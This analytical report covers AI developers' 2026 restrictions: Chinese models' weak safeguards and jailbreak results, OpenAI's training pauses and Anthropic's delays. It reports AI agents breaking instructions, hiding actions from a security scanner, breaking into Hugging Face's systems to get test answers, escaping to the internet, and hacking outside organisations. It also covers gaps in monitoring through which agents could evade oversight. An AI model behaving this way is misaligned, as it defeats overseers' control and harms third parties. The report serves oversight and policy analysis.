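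Developers can also save computing power through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They had not proved it, and Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness in cyber tasks. American developers block many requests for help with hacking, which leaves fewer answers on that subject to train on. If distillation is important, followers will usually stay somewhat behind the leader's released models.

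When a Chinese developer openly publishes a model and its training methods, its domestic rivals can use both, so one company's advance soon helps the others. By November 2025, CAISI saw more Chinese companies building models near the domestic frontier.

Domestic chips have contributed less. A senior Commerce official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, could produce no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. The Financial Times reported two months later that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia's. Chinese chip production may grow, but it does not explain how Chinese developers kept up in 2024 and 2025.

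The restrictions did not cut off money either. The Commerce Department blacklisted Z.ai, then called Zhipu, in January 2025. Seventeen months later, the company released what CAISI thought was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Its revenue has doubled every year since 2022, and its market value rose from $7 billion to $65 billion in the six months after its shares began trading in January 2026. So Z.ai was gaining customers and investors, when losing them could have put it further behind.

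### Did the controls fail, or do they work slowly?

One reading is that the controls failed to widen the gap. Chinese developers were about eight months behind soon after the second round and about five months behind in April 2026. Most of the relaxations came too late to explain the narrowing, since Chinese developers had already closed much of the gap by early 2025.

On the other reading, the controls take effect late. Chips last for years, so developers could rely on the H800s they had bought until frontier training outgrew them. Kimi K3 is hard to reconcile with this view, which implies that its developer should have been running short of chips. According to scaling01, K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4, making it by far the largest open-weight model yet. Defenders of the late-effect view could reply that K3 still fell well short on the hardest cyber tests.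 But their view can't be tested unless they give a date by which the lag should grow. The new licences for the H200 will make a later test harder to interpret.

The controls may also have prevented Chinese developers from catching up completely, but the lag alone is not enough to establish this. A rough comparison is possible with companies that had unrestricted access to chips. In April 2025 Meta's best new open model, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 133 on Epoch's index, well below Alibaba's Qwen3 at 139. A year later Meta's Muse Spark scored 155 and the best Chinese model 152. Meta had spent heavily on staff as well as chips, so chips were not the only difference. Access to chips was also not enough by itself to put a company ahead of Chinese developers, since Mistral, a French company that faced no such controls, scored 135 in May 2025, below several Chinese models.

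Developers can therefore lose time in each round even if their lag stays steady. If the carry-over factor were 0.5, a constant seven-month gap would mean that they lost three and a half months in each round and regained as much before the next. The Chinese record is good evidence against compounding, but the controls may still have set Chinese developers back. The record also shows that followers in AI can advance quickly. Meta did so too, gaining 22 points in a year when the frontier gained about 12.

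### Safeguards in Chinese models

Independent tests have found weaker safeguards in Chinese models than in the leading American ones. In September 2025 CAISI tested models with a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working on. CAISI compared the models under a government plan to promote American AI, and the commerce secretary used the results to announce that American AI "dominates". But Britain's AISI has since found weak safeguards too. When DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a hacking task, AISI could usually get it to comply by asking again.

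The results for GLM-5.2 were more mixed. It refused most clearly malicious cyber requests even when CAISI used public jailbreaks, and no public hijacking attack worked on it. But in ten longer tasks it never refused to develop working exploits, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop offensive cyber work either. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes an evaluation in which GLM-5.2 was a few months behind in capability but much further behind in safety.

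The chip controls probably didn't cause this weakness. A developer short of chips might use fewer of them for safety work, but nobody seems to have measured that. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, gave DeepSeek and Z.ai a D for their safety practices. It gave the same grade to Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, neither of which faced a limit on chips. The decision to release model weights probably matters more. Once the weights are public, the developer can't monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and anyone can train away its refusals.

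These tests mostly cover misuse and provide little evidence about containment, although the hijacking tests are more relevant because they involve agents that use tools. If the know-how claim is right, Chinese developers should be some months behind in containment, but outsiders know too little about their internal practice to check.

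## OpenAI's training pauses in 2026

OpenAI chose its restrictions itself, unlike the Chinese developers, and it has published long accounts of what went wrong and what it repaired. Most of the evidence about its containment know-how therefore comes from the company, with one limited outside check. Its restrictions in 2026 overlapped, and they covered different parts of the work:

| Restriction | Trigger | What stopped | Length and end |
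|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon model | Unwanted actions during internal use | Internal use of one model | Length not stated; limited use resumed some weeks before 20 July |
| Tool-using runs | Hugging Face incident in July | Frontier models running code or using internet tools in research clusters | Resumed piece by piece; some still stopped on 26 August |
| RL pause | Hugging Face incident | RL on the newest models meant for release | Two weeks; apparently over by 18 August |
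| Largest RL run | Hugging Face incident and Astra's abilities | One planned run for a future version of Astra | Between 10 and 39 days; ended 28 August |
| Astra | Possible critical hacking ability | Parts of its development, and its release | 27 days, from 7 August to 3 September |
| September pause | A model reached the internet on 20 September | Training, testing and internal use with tools, for the most capable models | 11 days; ended 1 October |
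| GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal safety tests | Public release | Still held back on 18 November |

### An early halt to internal use

Before the summer, OpenAI had allowed limited internal use of a model trained to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when this model met a restriction, it kept trying where earlier models had given up. In one test, it was told to report its results only inside the company, but it got around its limits and posted the results on a public website. In another, it disguised its actions so that a security scanner would not stop it.

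OpenAI withdrew the model from internal use and turned these failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and built a monitor that reviews a whole session instead of one action at a time. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the sessions that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access, and saw no serious attempt to get around the safeguards in the following weeks.

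OpenAI clearly gained know-how from this halt, but it needed the earlier period of use to discover the problem. The company concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do. The improvement was also narrow. On 20 July, the day OpenAI published its account, its investigators linked other agents at the company to an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. By then OpenAI monitored most of its internal coding agents, but not the tests in which the attack began.

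### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI had been testing how well several models could hack, with fewer safeguards than its products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to one research model that the company never meant to release. Many copies of it worked as agents on separate tasks, without permission to contact each other or the internet. They did both, then broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems, largely to find answers to the test. The agents rarely gave up on a task, even one that looked impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly. Of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other, 93% were among those 198.

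OpenAI had missed early signs. In late May, one team noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the staff who dealt with a related failure on 5 July did not understand what this meant. They rebuilt the affected service and the tests resumed. The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, and OpenAI's security staff received the alert that exposed them on 19 July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that watching agents' logs closely was "101 of agent monitoring".

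Delangue's criticism is fair, because OpenAI already knew much of what it needed to contain its models but didn't apply all of it in its tests. The versions it provided to customers had instructions, filters and automatic reviews that the tests left out. When OpenAI later repeated this kind of test with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, the models' tendency to attack the surrounding systems fell, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more.

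### The summer stops

OpenAI first stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided workload by workload what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its newest models meant for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that pause on 18 August, describing it in the past tense and giving no starting date. The largest planned RL run stayed on hold while OpenAI used smaller runs to test how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the large run on 28 August and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

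OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra, which had no part in the Hugging Face incident, over concerns about hacking. On 7 August the company concluded that the model might have reached the critical level for hacking in the Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier developer had slowed one of its own models over hacking before.

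By 1 September OpenAI was confident that Astra had reached the critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It released Astra two days later, with limited access to the most advanced hacking abilities. Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run so far, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). So the summer's restrictions delayed OpenAI's strongest model by a few weeks at most, unless the company had planned to release it before August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted at the time that OpenAI was pausing some work but not stopping.

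### Eleven days in September

The next incident probably happened on 20 September, though news reports disagree about the date. OpenAI's statement of 23 October, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), gives that date and says training restarted on 1 October. OpenAI published the statement with a longer post, *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Asianet Newsable quotes the post as saying that training resumed 11 days after the pause began, which fits only 20 September. Agency copy carried by NDTV gives 2 September, probably because the zero was dropped.

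During a training run, a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet and sent queries to a public chatbot. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the response. Forkast publishes machine-written articles, and this one mixes up two of the July cases, but here it draws on OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI's monitors flagged the model within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at the alert three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later. A review found that the monitors had missed other attempts to do the same thing.

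OpenAI then stopped training and testing all its most capable models, and stopped using them internally with tools. This pause was much broader than the one in August, which had covered only reinforcement learning on models meant for release.

OpenAI's last restriction was to withhold a model. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, confirms that the company was holding the model back to gain time to meet its safety standards.

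### Delays, computing and discarded work

OpenAI admits "great cost and delays to frontier research" but has not given a total in weeks or money. The two main training pauses lasted 25 days in total, about a third of the 73 days between 20 July and 1 October. The share of progress lost was probably smaller, because some training and other research continued during the first pause.

The second pause began between five and seven weeks after the first ended. If half of any gap closes in six months, the rate used earlier to illustrate the carry-over factor, more than four-fifths of a lag from the first pause would have remained when the second began. The lags from pauses this close together nearly add up, even for a developer that is good at catching up.

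Monitoring could delay OpenAI more than the pauses. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the models it covers. On a fixed number of chips, a workload that consisted entirely of running those models would take six weeks instead of five. Over a year, the delay would exceed the 25 days of pauses. OpenAI can reduce the delay by buying more chips, and the overhead varies widely between workloads but continues after a pause ends. OpenAI acknowledged in November that the safety cases it has introduced, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to proceed, also slow releases.

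The company also moved staff to security, safety and alignment, and says it has reserved "substantial compute" for testing its own defences. It gives no figures for either, so they are hard to compare with its spending on capability. Forkast reports that OpenAI planned new training runs to remove the tendency to misbehave from the model involved in the September incident. If OpenAI discarded finished training, the September pause set it back by more than 11 days.

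Training without live internet access seems to have been less costly. OpenAI replaced live access with what it calls an "offline world", a large store of saved web pages that models can search and browse. It considers the live internet unnecessary for training and most testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. Physically disconnecting data centres would be much more expensive. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said research teams would have to move to data centres around the world and doubted that the extra security would be worth it.

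### Stronger walls and more alarms

In the summer OpenAI worked on isolation and monitoring. It put stronger barriers around any workload that runs model-written code, removed shared services that might have flaws, and reduced accounts' permanent permissions. It aimed to prevent a model from reaching the internet by breaking through just one barrier. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first, so the rest of its research waited longer.

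OpenAI now monitors all RL training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, and every use of Astra with tools. Detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass suspicious cases to stronger automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any reasoning they can read. After the most serious alerts, staff should stop the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also wrote clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, which addressed the confusion in May and July.

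OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may overstate the system's effectiveness, because the company had used hindsight to improve how its monitors detect these kinds of behaviour. A more informative test of the models themselves gave them the hardest hacking tasks along with a tempting chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. With no production safeguards in place, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of the tests and Astra never did. But OpenAI designed this test after the incident and trained Astra to respect such limits, so the result is better evidence that the company could correct a known fault than that it had found previously unknown ones.

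OpenAI had already cut its frontier models off from the live internet during training, but the model had still got outside its offline environment. During the September pause, the company had teams of agents, built on its models with the strongest hacking abilities, attack its research environments to test their defences, a practice known as red-teaming. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, some of which let them leave their isolated environments. They also found ways for agents to communicate when they should not have been able to.

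OpenAI had kept a few outside connections for purposes such as logging and checking identities. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the red-teaming agents found weaknesses in almost all the services involved that gave them limited internet access. They found no easy route to the internet that they could also hide from the monitors. OpenAI patched the software, tightened its network and improved its shutdown systems before restarting. It has since made such red-teaming part of the safety cases that determine whether frontier training can go ahead.

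### An outside check with limits

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes how one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, tested part of this system from 21 July to 11 August. They wanted to know how much of the agents' activity OpenAI monitored, and whether agents could turn the monitoring off or get around it. They could read OpenAI's internal code and the monitors' instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers.

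METR found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring system. One could have kept hundreds of an agent's recent actions away from the monitors, and two settings could have switched off monitoring for new agents. METR estimated that only about 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from models at least as strong as GPT-5.5 was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. These findings support the view that OpenAI's problem was partly that its monitoring didn't cover all agent activity.

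The review cannot show how much the pauses helped, because it assessed the monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July and left out the changes OpenAI was making during those three weeks. OpenAI later said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* explains that OpenAI could remove sensitive information from that summary and that the evaluators could not independently disclose what it removed.

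Still, the review found faults that OpenAI had apparently missed in a system the company was relying on. Repeating the review after 1 October and comparing the results would give much better evidence of progress than OpenAI's own account.

### Who else learned from it

Some of the security work helped others directly. The red-teaming agents found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many web programs use. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February without realising it was a security problem, and had not released a new version. They released one after OpenAI told them about the flaw, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI also reported other weaknesses to the makers of the affected software, so rivals that use the same software can install the repairs without finding the flaws themselves.

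OpenAI also warned more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, which it found in a broad review of what its models had done since the Hugging Face incident. The warnings let the organisations check their own systems, but they are mainly a sign of how often containment had failed.

Rivals can learn from the published accounts too. OpenAI described the misbehaviour that led to the incident, the gaps in its monitoring and the general design of the replacement. Anthropic has also begun to restrict internet access for its newest models, according to The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access*. But Anthropic had incidents of its own, so it may not have needed OpenAI's example.

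A containment failure can also spread knowledge of how to make models more capable. OpenAI's long-horizon model publicly posted a better way to train a small language model. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries in the same public contest cite the method, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing at the time. This small training trick did not change the competition between OpenAI and Anthropic, but leaking a more important method might.

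### Learning by stopping, or by running?

The argument that the pauses built know-how rests on comparing July with September. In July, eight days passed between the agents' break-in at Hugging Face and the alert that exposed them. In September, monitors flagged the model within 15 minutes, and it reached a chatbot rather than taking over another company's servers. The models and tasks were different, so better safeguards may not explain all of the improvement. But OpenAI had not been monitoring the relevant tests at all in July, and its monitoring of the September training run came from work done during the summer restrictions.

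The September incident also shows that the summer work had left much undone. OpenAI had evidently become much better at noticing an escape than at preventing or stopping one. It had restarted its largest RL run on 28 August after putting new safety requirements in place, and 23 days later a model got past its limits. The automatic shutdown failed, monitors missed other attempts, and red-teaming then found weaknesses in almost every remaining connection.

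American nuclear engineers also stopped for six months after the Baneberry leak, yet had two more failures in the year they restarted. OpenAI's August pause was much shorter, so its failure to solve every problem is not strong evidence against pausing, though it does suggest that two weeks of repairs may not be enough to make the next run safe.

OpenAI might have found the same flaws by red-teaming its systems while training continued. No comparable developer is known to have tried that under the same conditions, so the effect of stopping is hard to separate from the effect of the extra work. Stopping prevented training runs from causing further accidents during the repairs. It also gave the security staff more leverage, since researchers could not resume until the new safeguards were ready.

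The September pause was also unusually favourable to learning because security staff kept access to frontier models. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that tools built around its frontier hacking models had secured the company "far beyond what we could have unassisted". OpenAI sells access to such models, so he has an interest in saying this. But if he is right, a developer that had fallen behind in capability would have found fewer flaws in the same 11 days. OpenAI's experience therefore supports both the idea that a short pause can build know-how at the frontier and the worry that a developer needs frontier models to build it.

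Some gains may not carry over from one model to the next. On 1 September, OpenAI described Astra as its most aligned model so far, in part because it stayed within its authorised scope much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Within a month, according to the account Reuters relayed, OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its scope. Network repairs stay in place when a new model arrives, but OpenAI has to establish the new model's behaviour again.

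## Anthropic's withheld models and delayed training in 2026

Anthropic restricted its work about as often as OpenAI did in 2026, but it mostly held back finished models while training continued. It has also said more about what caution cost it, and an outside group measured how fast it was advancing during the same months. Anthropic chose all of these restrictions except the one on exports:

| Restriction | Stage | What stopped | When |
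|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos-class models | Release | Access for everyone except a small group of partners | February to June |
| Export restriction | Use | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which went offline | June |
| Cyber evaluations | Testing | Tests of hacking ability by outside evaluators | From July |
| Higher-risk RL | Training | Reinforcement learning in the riskier environments | Several weeks |
| Newer models | Release | General release of some models, until filters against misuse improve | Still in force on 30 November |
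| Next base model | Training | The start of pretraining | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| 14-day wait | Internal use | Capability research with each new frontier model | Two weeks per model |

### Four months without a public Mythos

According to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the company had its first Mythos-class models in February but let only partners working on cyber defence use them until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking and made them generally available. He gave this account in October, in a reply on X to a critic from the advocacy group Encode AI (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). Amodei thought the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

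He gave no figure, and the loss was probably commercial. Anthropic had already trained the model and could use it to build successors, so the delay did little to reduce its research lead. But the company lost selling time, and AI models go out of date quickly. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of the company's revenue in one quarter. If a model sells best in the six months after its developer finishes it, a four-month delay takes up two-thirds of that period. This probably overstates the loss, since the revenue figure also reflects how often Anthropic replaces its own models.

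The Chinese model GLM-5.3 provides a rough check on Amodei's claim. According to Constantin, Anthropic said in October that GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's lead over that rival in this one skill had therefore mostly disappeared after about eight months, and most customers could not use Mythos for half of that time.

Anthropic's revenue shows no obvious damage from the Mythos delay. It grew by 145% in the second quarter, when Mythos was closed to most customers for much of the time, and by 45% in the third, after the general release. Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slower growth to customers' dislike of Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, Fable's problems with data retention, and OpenAI's impressive Astra. He thinks Anthropic regained the best product with Opus 5.5, released on 22 September. If so, the delay had left no visible gap in Anthropic's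 products by the time the company postponed pretraining. But this is one writer's judgement, and revenue might have grown faster with Mythos on sale.

### Offline in June, a partial stop in July

In June an export restriction took two finished models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline. There is no sign that the restriction stopped training, and Anthropic finished training another model in July.

The July restrictions had more to do with containment. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations, which the company discovered by reviewing 141,000 test runs. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had announced that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's breaches happened during misconfigured tests going back to April. In its August post *Improving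 our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said that it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. An RL environment is a set of tasks and simulated tools that a model practises with.

Anthropic continued a great deal of training despite this pause. METR later examined Anthropic's internal data and found three unreleased models, which it called Models 2, 3 and 4. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic completed them in July, in August or September, and in September or October, respectively. Without the pause, Anthropic might have finished them sooner or they might have scored higher, but it was still completing a new model every month or two.

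### Six weeks of pretraining

In September, Amodei had asked the rest of the industry to slow down too, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* summarises the plan as three stages: independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between developers in democratic countries, and eventually some coordination with China. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support, and OpenAI also agreed to admit evaluators. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold China back.

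Anthropic then unilaterally delayed its next model. In its prospectus of 26 October, quoted by Tech Trenches, it said it had "recently" decided to put off pretraining a new base model "for more than a month" to protect its models' weights against theft. In the second part of his essay, on 30 November, Amodei described a delay of at least six weeks and gave better alignment as another reason. According to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, he said no specific incident had caused the delay. He also said Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by January.

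Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" because American developers are usually at most a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese ones by more than six to 12 months. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead and between 12% and 23% of the lead he claims over China. Epoch AI's index had Chinese developers about five months behind in April, so by that measure the delay would use up more than a quarter of the lead.

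The delay should set Anthropic back by less than six weeks. Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* reports that Amodei, in a note to the essay, says smaller-scale work continues and will recover some of the lost time, though far from all of it. This is plausible, since developers use much of their research computing for experiments. The setback will also take time to appear, because a base model still has to go through reinforcement learning and testing before it can be sold. Sales at the end of 2026 therefore cannot be used to measure the delay's effect.

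Yeni Şafak quotes more fully the prospectus's warning about slower capability gains, which compares Anthropic with "competitors that do not adopt similar constraints". Zvi interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will admit evaluators on its own but will slow down in other ways only if the whole industry does. That reading is hard to reconcile with a delay that Anthropic disclosed in the same document and that no rival had joined. Perhaps the company sees a few weeks spent on security as different from a general slowdown.

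Zvi also points to a claim that is closer to the idea that delays compound. Anthropic's business plan centers on having its models build their successors, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. If Anthropic believes that, it should worry far more about limits on using AI for research than about releasing a product late.

So far Anthropic has not lost access to money, a loss that could make a temporary lag grow. At the end of June it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments, and in November it raised $81 billion in its stock-market listing. Its shares rose by 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. Tech Trenches cautions that the index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy it, so the rise is poor evidence of what investors thought of the delay. Delay is still expensive, because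 Anthropic has promised to pay at least $417 billion for chips and servers whatever happens to its business.

### An acceleration during the restrictions

METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings on 5 November. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

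METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, though it considered that share very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Researchers told METR that they mainly used the models as assistants and that fully autonomous work contributed less.

The estimate may be too high because the index measures tasks that are easy to check, where models may improve faster than they do elsewhere, and because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. It could also prove too low in future if AI takes over more kinds of research. In informal polls, employees with access to the strongest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight because employees had put little effort into them and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

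Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material from the report, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this makes the work harder to verify. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. Publishing them would also have helped rivals catch up, so Anthropic's commercial interest and its safety argument both favored withholding them.

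Anthropic evidently sped up in a year when it withheld Mythos for four months and paused some reinforcement learning. Those restrictions cannot have slowed it very much in absolute terms, although it might have advanced faster without them. METR studied only Anthropic in this report, so the estimate does not show whether Anthropic gained or lost ground on its rivals.

Faster progress does increase the capability gains lost in each week of delay. If Anthropic now advances twice as fast, a six-week delay loses as much progress as a 12-week delay did before. Across METR's whole range, the equivalent is about eight to 18 weeks at the old speed.

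The findings also show that measuring a gap with released models alone can be misleading. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The wider acceleration becomes clear only when METR adds the internal models. METR judged that Anthropic's public risk report from August also understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

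METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion. Zvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that Anthropic seems to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

### How a 14-day wait affects compounding

If AI is responsible for most of Anthropic's acceleration, each model helps build the next, which could make a lead grow. The 14-day wait weakens this feedback because capability researchers have to work with the previous model for two more weeks.

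The progress lost by waiting depends on how much the new model would speed up the company's research. A two-week wait loses a little over one day of progress if the model would raise the pace by 10%, and seven days if it would double the pace. The staff polls suggest the higher figure, because employees reported twice the gain they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, but METR's doubts about the polls apply here too.

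Three models finished training between July and October. Had the rule covered all three, Anthropic would have lost between about four and 21 days of progress in those four months. Because the models came only weeks apart, little of one loss would have faded before the next. Even if the delay from a single model is trivial, repeated delays could therefore add up to more than the postponement of pretraining, provided that rivals do not adopt the rule and that new models speed up research as much as the estimate assumes.

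A wait that every developer observed would have a different effect. Amodei wants American law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* describes the proposal as a limit on full recursive self-improvement, meaning that a model could not produce its own successor without people. Profile describes a broader ban on using frontier models to develop the next generation.

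A ban on fully autonomous development would have changed little in 2026, because people still directed the research. A broad ban would have lasted longer than the interval between Anthropic's recent models, so Anthropic's researchers would usually have been working with a model at least one generation old. If all the leading developers kept to such a ban, the frontier would move more slowly, so the same lag would mean a smaller difference in capability, though a follower would not necessarily catch up in weeks. Chinese developers could keep using their newest models unless their government imposed a similar wait.

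Besides the legal wait, the November essay proposes mandatory risk assessments, independent testing, evaluators inside companies, and a power to block the training or use of models whose safeguards have not kept up with their abilities. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei named no bill or sponsor for the wait, so at the end of November Anthropic's 14-day wait applied only to Anthropic.

### What the safety staff did with the time

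Anthropic moved more than 100 employees to safety work during the delay. It had moved dozens of specialists in earlier months, according to Profile. The employees moved during the delay are about 2% of the company's roughly 5,300 employees, but they would be a much larger share of those who train models.

The company also says that it fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It is replacing outside services with its own software where it can, and has built isolated computing environments with physical and software barriers around the weights. This account is better evidence of know-how than a headcount because it describes finished work. But the number of fixes alone does not show how serious the problems were or how many remain.

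Much of this work protects the weights from theft, but it also helps with containment, which means keeping a model from getting out. An isolated environment makes both theft and escape harder, and each outside service that Anthropic removes is one less connection that a model could exploit. OpenAI's red-teaming agents had found weaknesses in such connections.

Anthropic had plenty to improve. Its models had broken into other organisations' systems months before it noticed, and Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day the company announced it. No later test shows whether the repairs have worked. OpenAI's monitoring at least had a short outside review, but METR's November report on Anthropic covered the speed of research instead.

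The terms of the delay nevertheless favour learning. Safety staff can still study Anthropic's newest models, including those it has not released, while more people join them. The 14-day rule may help further because it exempts security and alignment work, so for two weeks safety researchers can use each new model while their colleagues in capability research must wait. This is the opposite of the usual worry about pauses, that they take frontier systems away from the people who need to study them. Two weeks may be too short to find a serious fault, however, since the company took about three months to notice the breaches that began in April.

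### What nobody outside can verify

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. Anthropic also decides for itself when its safety work is good enough. Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That risk is better evidence that a delay happened than of how long it was, since a company can always measure a delay from an optimistic date.

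The 14-day rule is harder still to check. Anthropic decides which projects count as capability research, and Tech Trenches found no commitment in the essay to log how staff use a new model during the wait. Amodei suggests that an evaluator inside the company could judge which projects count. But Zvi writes that developers have not given evaluators the full employee-level access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

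Critics also point out that Anthropic kept selling new products. It released Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its listing. The critics are right that the restrictions hardly interrupted its business that autumn. But these releases don't disprove the pretraining delay, because it affects a later generation of models.

The timing of the announcements is suspicious but proves little. The June essay appeared three days after Anthropic's draft prospectus, and both of Amodei's essays appeared within about ten weeks of the listing. Tech Trenches sees a habit of putting "the fear and the fundraising in the same week", but admits that nobody can prove it was deliberate. The delay to pretraining was first disclosed among the risks in the prospectus, where a company is unlikely to advertise its virtues. Still, a reputation for care may attract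 investors, staff and customers, and Amodei says it helps with recruiting.

Anthropic could also gain from the proposed law, because a company that has just raised $81 billion can afford testing and waiting periods more easily than a smaller developer trying to reach the frontier. A draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, which leaked in October, was much weaker than the November essay's proposal. According to Tech Trenches, only the Commerce Department could have asked a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill would also have overridden some state safety rules. After critics objected, Anthropic said it would revise that part, and Amodei later wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law.

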